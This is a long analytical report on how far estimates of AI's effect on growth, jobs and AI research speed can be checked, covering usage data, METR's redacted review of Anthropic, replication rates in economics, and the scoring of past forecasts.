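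The users differ from the workforce. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations in the Claude app and 52% of enterprise use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but only 0.7% of conversations in the app. To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by how over-represented it is. This shrinks the estimate based on Anthropic's measure by 93% and the one based on Microsoft's by 42%.

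The 93% is probably too high. Dividing an occupation's score by how over-represented it is makes sense if the score rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe a measure in which extra conversations make no difference once a task has passed the minimum. They give computer programmers a score of 75%. Computing occupations are over-represented about 9.5 times in the app, so dividing would reduce that score to about 8%. Most of those tasks would presumably still pass the minimum if Claude had somewhat fewer programmers among its users.

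None of these estimates is a good measure of AI's effect on jobs. For six of the ten sets of scores, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before ChatGPT appeared. The exercise does show that an economist who uses one company's records should repeat the analysis with another's. That requires at least two companies to publish detailed data, and OpenAI's data were too coarse for the main comparison.

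Yin and Ogut also reran one of Anthropic's published results, which brings that result to level 4. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034. They treat this as some validation of their measure, although it compares one prediction with another. The rerun gives about 0.5 points, which is close, and correcting for Claude's users cuts the relationship by 45%. (Yin and Ogut provide their own data and replication files only on request.)

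### Results that a company may not publish

Open data cannot correct for studies that are never published. Suppose a company runs ten trials of its AI tool and finds time savings of 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. The average is 10%. If it publishes only the best five, readers see an average of 15%, even if outsiders successfully rerun all five.

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. It also reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the preceding months, partly for this reason. One was Tom Cunningham, who compiled the list of fourteen growth forecasts. According to WIRED, he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company.

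OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said that the team's work was rigorous and that the company had widened its scope since hiring its first chief economist. In an internal memo obtained by WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems AI raises.

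The memo and the departure of a named researcher are fairly firm evidence of a dispute inside OpenAI. The broader claim that the company held back unfavourable results depends on the unnamed sources. They may be right, but a reader cannot know how close they were to the decisions, or whether the papers had other weaknesses.

Companies sometimes publish results that don't suit them. When OpenAI released GDPval, a model from its competitor Anthropic scored best. That may have been commercially awkward for OpenAI, but it didn't weaken the case that AI can do valuable work. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, reported that young workers' rate of finding jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14%, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no systematic rise in unemployment. Neither example shows what else the two companies found but did not publish.

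### Outside review of data that stay secret

A company can also let an outsider examine private data and publish a judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so with Anthropic's data about the company's own research, judging how much AI is speeding up AI development. This speedup matters to any economic forecast that assumes a rate of progress in AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores of unreleased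 models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

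METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had left material out and whether its findings depended on that material. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

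Readers can still assess part of the case using METR's published analysis of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. These results support some acceleration, but without the redacted evidence, readers have little reason to prefer an estimate of 2 over one of 1.5.

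The 80% is harder to assess. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses this model:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up only 1.46 times. To double the speed, computing power must double too. Whether to attribute the extra computing power to AI depends partly on definitions, since the company might not have bought it without AI. But the actual amounts are a matter of fact, and readers would need them to choose between Tadepalli's estimate and METR's.

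The assessment is therefore at level 1 for the public, even though an outsider has seen the data. Readers get the opinion of a competent, unpaid evaluator that had access to the data. This is stronger evidence than the company's word, as a second review from the same project shows.

By August 2026, Anthropic had said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and calling a higher value plausible. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the private estimate was to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its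 own early warning threshold.

METR had also criticised Anthropic in an earlier review, published in May. METR (2026) wrote that a previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The terms of such reviews vary. Anthropic could veto publication of a lighter review in October, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not use the veto and made no redactions.

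Evaluators that want continued access to companies have a reason to soften their criticism, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of its team members, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

A House of Commons committee has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

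## Are academic and official estimates easier to check?

Economics journals already have a procedure for evidence that an outsider could inspect but nobody can publish, the kind Anthropic and the committee chair were arguing about. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors who cannot release their data to say whether they could give a private copy to the association's data editor or to an outside replicator. Consultancies, banks and AI companies have no such rule for their forecasts. But journals apply this rule only when a paper is close to acceptance, and most findings about AI and the economy reach the press and governments well before that, as working papers.

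### What the journals require

The American Economic Association publishes the American Economic Review and several other leading journals. Authors must submit their data, the code that cleaned and analysed it, and instructions detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the work. The association then runs the code and compares the output with the article before accepting it. This takes a lot of labour, and according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor*, more than 200 students have helped verify nearly 3,000 manuscripts.

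Authors with confidential data can get a limited exception. They normally still have to publish the code, keep the data for at least five years, help people who try to replicate the work, and explain how someone else could get the data and at what cost. A promise to send data on request generally isn't enough if the authors decide who gets them.

Economics journals differ in how they enforce their data policies. University of Mannheim slides from 2023 show that all the top journals had a data policy, but that the Quarterly Journal of Economics and the Journal of Political Economy had no data editor to check compliance.

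None of this applies to a working paper. Its authors decide what to release, and readers often can't tell whether anyone else has rerun the analysis.

### How often a rerun succeeds

A decade ago, attempts to rerun economics papers failed more often than they worked. In *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, Chang and Li (2015) tried to reproduce the main results of 67 macroeconomic papers from 13 respected journals, using the original authors' files. They succeeded with 22 papers (33%) without help. With the original authors' help, they reproduced 29 of 59 (49%), after excluding eight papers that needed confidential data or software they didn't have. Their standard was lenient. If a paper estimated that a dollar of government spending raises GDP by two dollars, any result above one dollar counted as a success.

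Chang and Li replicated the results of 59% of papers from journals that required authors to submit data and code, and 21% of papers from other journals. The most common cause of failure was missing files.

Two large projects published in Nature in April 2026 give newer reproducibility rates, which differ mainly because the projects chose their papers differently. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 papers, 79 of them in economics, published in 2022 or 2023 in 12 journals that require data and code. Teams organised by the Institute for Replication reran the papers' analyses and reproduced about 85% of the published results. They describe their sample as highly selective and the rate as a possible upper bound.

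In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 across 62 journals. They could get the authors' data for only 24% of them. They tested 143 papers and reproduced the published numbers exactly for 54% and at least closely for 74%, where "closely" usually meant within 15% of the original effect.

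Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, gives these rates:

| What the analysts had | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Original source data and the written description | 11% | 38% |

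Economics papers did better than papers in most other fields. Data were available for 40 of the 102 economics papers, and analysts could rebuild the data for two more. Of the 33 papers tested, 67% were exactly reproducible and 73% were at least approximately reproducible. If the untested papers with available or rebuildable data had done equally well, an outsider could have reproduced about 30% of the economics papers in the sample.

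These rates are the right comparison for any claim that consultancies' estimates are less reproducible than academics', but the result depends on which rate is used. Someone with only a consultancy's PDF and method note has less to work with than the analysts in the bottom row, who had the source data. Academic papers are also hard to reproduce from so little material. Journals achieve the 85% rate by requiring files and checking them, so it is weak evidence of whether academics are more careful than consultants.

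Rerunning the code also doesn't catch every mistake. The teams behind the 110 reruns found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including some with large numbers of duplicated observations. When they made other reasonable choices with the same data, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and kept their direction. When they measured the outcome differently, only 45% did. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, so the true rate may be lower than 72%. But the median effect hardly changed, and only three papers lost all their significant results.

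Checking a paper with complete files is also getting easier. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI-assisted system that fetches a paper's files, runs the code and compares the results with the published tables. It fully reproduced 237 of 251 political science papers with accessible files. The system would not help check a paper whose data are private.

### A well-known paper that MIT disowned

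In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It reported that scientists at a materials science lab discovered more after the lab adopted AI, but were less happy in their work. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. According to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, cited it.

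In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. They passed the concerns on, and MIT began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy law.

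The Congressional Research Service's briefing is dated 27 March, about seven weeks after MIT began its review and seven weeks before the announcement. Its analysts could not have known about the review.

Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, which might eventually have stopped it. Rerunning the code might not have helped, because code can run without errors on unreliable data. The American Economic Association's requirement to document the source of the data is more relevant, since an editor who knows the source can contact it. But in this case, a reader who knew the field raised the alarm.

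The case shows that coverage in Nature and praise from a Nobel laureate don't mean that anyone has seen the data. It provides little evidence of how common bad data are in economics.

### Private payroll data, and what others found without them

The study of young workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also depends on data that outsiders can't see, but other researchers have tested its claims with their own data. The study's data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The main analysis follows 3.5 to 5 million of them. ADP does not allow the records to be published and may review the paper for confidential information. The economists provide their code on request, but the American Economic Association's rule requires more than that, even when the data are confidential.

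Readers can still check the headline figure of 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. The economists also publish results for each occupation and update them monthly alongside the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. The 19% is therefore at level 2.

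It is harder to follow how the figure has changed over time, because readers have to email the lab for earlier versions of the paper, according to the web page by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Those versions gave a decline of 13%, then 16%, both adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, which would have given 15% when the paper first reported 13%. On that simpler measure, the decline has grown by four percentage points, rather than the six you get by comparing 19% with 13%.

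The economists ran the best test with different data themselves, using the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so chance variation in the survey alone doesn't explain the difference.

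The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a fall of 7 points and the survey shows a rise of 25. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, which has a disproportionate share of large employers and includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout.

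Other evidence is also mixed. Government records by age and industry show a decline similar to the one in the payroll data, although some of it may have begun before ChatGPT. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that the effects on jobs in Denmark are smaller than 1%. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to ADP's payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted the decline. The results may differ because the teams used different data or because they identified junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler gave the other team their remote-work data, but they cannot rerun the analysis on the payroll records.

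Private data also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much a result depends on data cleaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran one of their 2025 estimates, which compares workers within the same firm, after improving how they match job titles to occupations. The decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant, while the decline for the next most exposed fifth stayed at 10 to 12%. They report this in an appendix. In the main text, they also report that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 points when they account for how many workers in each occupation have a degree. Few authors are as candid about results that weaken their own paper, and readers who cannot access the data depend on that candor.

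Overall, the evidence better supports a decline in young people's employment in exposed office work than a 19% fall across the whole economy. It doesn't establish that AI is the cause, and the economists don't claim that it is.

### The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

In the summer of 2025, Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published a report on companies' use of generative AI. Its headline figure spread quickly. The Law Gazette called the report an "academic study" and noted that people credited it with causing a trillion-dollar fall in the value of AI shares.

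Accounts differed on what the 95% meant. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were seeing no return, but also quoted the report's description of the 5% of pilots that were "extracting millions in value". Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. A pilot that saves a company $50,000 a year produces a return, but it fails by the last two definitions.

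Accounts of the method also differ. According to Fortune, the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 public deployments of AI. According to other coverage, they conducted 52 interviews, surveyed 153 senior leaders and examined about 300 deployments. If the 5% came from the 153 leaders, it would represent about eight people.

The figure may have come from the following adoption numbers. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. By that count, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot got a system into production. The other 95% includes the 40% that never evaluated such a system and so could not have failed with one. For general tools such as ChatGPT, more than 80% had run a pilot and about 40% had deployed one,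 which is roughly half of those that ran a pilot.

BigDATAwire reports two other figures that are hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and those that companies built themselves 33% of the time. Deployment isn't the same as profit, so all three figures could be correct, but only if the 95% measures something different from the other two. BigDATAwire criticised the report for hardly explaining how it calculated the 95%, and noted the project's ties to companies that develop AI agent technology.

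The 95% figure is therefore at level 1, like the consultancy figures it resembles. Most companies may indeed have had little to show for generative AI by mid-2025, and few respondents to McKinsey's company survey attributed significant profits to AI. But the NANDA figure adds little to that evidence, despite MIT's name on the cover.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known academic estimate of automation risk comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used these labels to train an algorithm that estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations from nine O\*NET characteristics. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

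In a detailed 2025 critique, a researcher at the University of Bath concluded that the study isn't robust enough to produce reliable results. The researcher advised against using machine learning to estimate AI's effect on the workforce and found similar problems in recent work on generative AI. The main difficulty is that the algorithm can extend the researchers' judgement to 632 more occupations but can't correct it. If the group was too optimistic about robots in the 70 occupations, the algorithm repeats the mistake for similar jobs, and a good statistical fit won't reveal it.

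Frey and Osborne say they estimated what technology could do over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. This is a fair reply to people who use later job counts to claim the study was wrong. It doesn't answer the criticism of the labels, which are just as uncertain when the figure is quoted correctly.

The study's disclosure is better than its reputation suggests. Frey and Osborne printed all 70 labels and the probability for every occupation, so anyone with employment statistics can redo the calculation or change the 70% cut-off. This puts the study at level 2, above all the McKinsey, PwC and Goldman Sachs figures. By contrast, the Bath critique's data are available on request.

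### The IMF, the OECD and Epoch

The IMF and the OECD publish many of their AI estimates in their own series of papers, where journals' rules don't apply. The estimates can still be quite open. The IMF's study of Europe uses Acemoglu's framework and two of his inputs, including his estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, a reader who prefers Aghion and Bunel's 50% can multiply the IMF's result by 50/23, or about 2.2, without seeing any of its files. Redoing the estimate for one country also requires that country's exposed share and labour share. The study is therefore at about level 2.

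The OECD's estimates in *Miracle or Myth?* are also at about level 2, but they are harder to adjust. Readers can compare results for different speeds of adoption. However, the OECD feeds the gains through a model of the whole economy, so doubling adoption does not necessarily double growth. Readers can roughly estimate the effect of a different assumption, but they need the model to get the exact result.

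Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how computing power produces more capable AI, how that AI automates tasks, and how the extra output pays for more investment and research. Anyone can change the assumptions in an online interactive version and see the new growth path. A sceptic could make investment slower or automation harder and find out which change brings 30% growth down to 3%. That is more than level 2 normally allows, although someone who rejects the equations would need to change the code.

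The most extreme growth forecast on Cunningham's list is thus one of the easiest to experiment with. Readers can use the online model to see which assumptions produce explosive growth, but not to check whether those assumptions are right.

### Where academic work only looks more open

| Figure | What outsiders get | What they lack | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner-Rodgers's results on AI and discovery | The paper | Data they can trust | 1 |
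| 19% gap for young workers | Results for each occupation | Payroll records, public code | 2 |
| 95% of company pilots | Outline of interviews and survey | The calculation | 1 |
| 47% of US employment | Labels and probabilities | A test of the labels | 2 |
| IMF, gains in Europe | Formula and borrowed inputs | Independent evidence for the inputs | About 2 |
| OECD, gains by country | Inputs and adoption scenarios | The model, to vary it exactly | About 2 |
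| Epoch's growth paths | A model they can run online | Evidence for key assumptions | 2, close to 3 |

Academic and official forecasters have one advantage over consultancies and banks, in that they usually state their assumptions. Stating them takes very little effort, and it was enough to let Aghion and Bunel critique Acemoglu's estimate in detail.

The advantage is much smaller for new evidence on what AI is doing to firms and workers, because the most informative data belong to payroll companies, AI companies and employers. An academic who signs a data agreement accepts much the same restrictions as a consultant with a client. Even exposure scores aren't always public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared many of them, thank two researchers for sharing theirs.

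A university's name is also a poor guide to the kind of work it appears on. The 85% reproduction rate applies to articles in 12 journals that require data and code, and none of the seven figures in the table comes from those journals.

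## Can these forecasts be checked against what happened?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth and jobs run to 2030 or later, so few can be checked yet. Many can never be checked because of how forecasters word them.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

The forecast "AI could add trillions to the economy" can't turn out to be wrong. It has no date, "add" could mean $2 trillion in one year or over thirty years, and "could" allows for no gain.

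To make the claim scoreable, a forecaster has to define the quantity, set a date, give a probability or range, and state the baseline. For a country with a $30 trillion economy, the forecast might be: "From the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, real GDP will grow by 3.2% a year in the official statistics, with an 80% chance of between 2.2% and 4.2%. Without AI, it would grow by 2% a year." Growth of 3.2% a year would make the economy $2 trillion larger by the start of 2030 than growth of 2%, so this is one precise version of the original claim.

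If growth turns out to be 1.5%, it falls outside the forecaster's 80% range. One miss proves little, because outcomes should fall outside an 80% range one time in five. But if a forecaster gives fifty such ranges and only twenty contain the outcome, the ranges are far too narrow.

The baseline is harder to check, because nobody will ever observe the economy without AI. Karger and colleagues list nine forecasts of US growth for 2025 to 2029 from banks, government agencies and others. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, subtracting these baselines gives an AI contribution of between −0.3 and +0.6 percentage points a year. Some of the baselines may already include an effect from AI.

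Acemoglu forecasts an effect of about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is far too small to detect by subtracting a baseline from GDP growth. Growth of 30% would need no subtraction, since no plausible baseline comes near it. The most extreme forecasts are therefore the easiest to refute, provided they have a date. For smaller effects, researchers can compare firms or occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but they have to assume that nothing else made the two groups diverge.

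An estimate of potential value can't be checked against what happened, even if it is for a specific year. PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate is for 2030, but PwC asks readers not to treat it as a growth forecast. If AI adds only $3 trillion that year, the potential may still have been $15.7 trillion, with most of it unused.

### McKinsey's 2015 estimate for connected devices

McKinsey has revisited one such estimate, for the internet of things (sensors and machines connected to computer networks). Its researchers wrote in Fortune (2015) that more than 150 applications could have an impact of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year in 2025. They added up the value of separate uses, as McKinsey later did for generative AI.

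Six years later, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, cut the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion. They also estimated that users had captured $1.6 trillion in value by 2020, which they described as in the lower end of the range in the 2015 scenarios for that year, $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

That description is generous, because $1.6 trillion is the top of the range for 2020 in McKinsey's own breakdown. The range starts at $740 billion, well below anything in the 2015 scenarios. Elsewhere, the same publication gives the value generated in 2020 as $1.3 trillion. McKinsey was clearly too optimistic at the high end, but the size of the error depends on which of its own figures for the outcome is used.

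No outside statistic can show whether these forecasts were right. Chui and colleagues relied on experts' judgement for both the adoption and the effect of each use, and they included consumer benefits that GDP leaves out. They also didn't adjust the estimates for risk or probability. 2025 is now over, but their lower range for that year was a new forecast made four years ahead. Their range for 2030 goes up to $12.6 trillion, so the most optimistic scenario is now roughly five years later.

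The reasons for the cut are more useful than the totals. Slower adoption explains 75% of the reduction at the top of the 2025 range, and smaller effects from each use explain the rest. About 70% of manufacturers had failed to get beyond pilot projects. Homes were the only one of nine settings where both the 2020 and 2025 estimates rose, partly because robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices spread faster than McKinsey had expected.

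One technology is only weak evidence about AI, and generative AI may spread faster because firms can use it on computers they already own. But slow adoption is also the main reason economists give for expecting modest gains from AI, and forecasts that add up gains across use cases are especially sensitive to the speed of adoption.

### A survey with scoring in mind

The study by Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities, meets nearly all the conditions for scoring. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, and their final sample has 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

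Respondents first forecast the economy given everything they believed about AI. They then forecast it again under each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not firms use it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can do housework in any home. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

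The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| Quantity | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Data that will settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Labour productivity growth per year, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Adults in the labour force, early 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
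| Unemployment, early 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, early 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | St. Louis Fed study |

Under the questions' rules, if the St. Louis Fed stops measuring AI use at work, the institute will appoint experts to choose a substitute source. Deciding which scenario came true takes more judgement, because respondents had to predict which one a panel of experts would pick at the end of 2030.

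In their summary of the study, Karger and colleagues call the forecasts "precise, falsifiable predictions" and expect to learn whose are most accurate. For growth up to 2030, they will learn little about which group is most accurate, because the overall median forecast is 2.5% for economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and 2.4% for the public. Individuals differ more, with a quarter of economists expecting 2% or less and another quarter 3% or more. Growth may not reveal much about AI either. The economists' median range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is 1% to 4%, so growth of 3.3% would fit both the rapid scenario and an ordinary run of good years.

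The study's best-known jobs figure, 10 million lost to AI by 2050 under rapid progress, cannot be scored in the same way. Karger and colleagues took the forecast share of adults in the labour force under slow progress, 59.2%, and subtracted the forecast share under rapid progress, 55.0%. They applied the 4.2-point gap to 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million, and rounded down. At most one of the two scenarios can happen, so even if progress is rapid, nobody will be able to observe the difference.

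The figure also depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and experienced and North American economists were under-represented. When the researchers gave those economists more weight, the median for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 58% to 55%. That drop amounts to about 8 million people, which is most of the headline figure, although the weights may also have changed the slow-progress median. Readers can see the effect of the weighting because an appendix gives both versions.

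The first results will come much sooner than 2030. The survey includes questions about unemployment and inflation in March 2026, GDP and productivity growth up to the last quarter of 2026, and the revenue of the top AI company at the end of the year. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects forecasts from users of a prediction site, also includes a forecast for 2027. Its median forecast is that total US employment will be up 1% by then, but down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035.

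### Forecasts of AI progress and revenue have mostly been too low

Forecasts of what AI can do and what AI companies earn have shorter deadlines, so more of them can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of these forecasts, including some of his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

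| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
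| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These misses aren't independent, however. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and that he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress in maths, programming and task length at once. The verdict on company leaders is also lenient, because according to Todd, things they expected within six months took six to eighteen, up to three times as long.

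A different set of forecasters predicted the result on the same maths test much more accurately. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error to about 13 points. These forecasts were too low, as Todd also found, but by smaller margins.

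AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years, is at the optimistic end. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later raised to about 75%. They report that aggregating by individual prediction instead of by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse measure. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

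None of this shows that forecasts of growth and jobs are also too low. Annualised revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of US GDP and measures what customers pay for AI, rather than how much more they produce with it. An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Its author notes that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

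Economists can also expect faster AI progress without forecasting higher growth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel of economists some of the same questions in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but both groups expected growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. This is partly because moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only 0.13 points to expected growth, by the medians in the table above. If these economists are too pessimistic about growth, they are probably more wrong about how rapid progress would affect the economy than about how likely it is.

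### What the economic data can show in late 2026

Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also found only small effects. The forecast was correct, but it was easy to get right because large economies usually change little over eighteen months and nobody had said how big an effect would count as large.

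British productivity data show how hard it will be to score more ambitious forecasts. Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* estimates that output per hour grew by an average of 1.1% a year over the two years to mid-2026, while official figures show a fall of 0.2% a year. The think tank used payroll and tax records instead of the official labour force survey, which has had problems since the pandemic. The gap of 1.3 points a year is equal to the top of the OECD's range for what AI could add in the most exposed countries. A forecast of 1% growth would be almost exactly right on the think tank's measure and clearly wrong on the official one, so forecasters have to name the data series as well as the quantity for their forecasts to be scored.

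Even if the higher figure is correct, it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Productivity growth improved in 12 of 19 sectors, including transport and health. The information and communications sector, which includes Britain's AI companies, contributes only slightly more to the total than it did in the late 2010s. The share of businesses that use AI doubled from 23% in autumn 2023 to 46% in June 2026, but only one in twenty uses it extensively.

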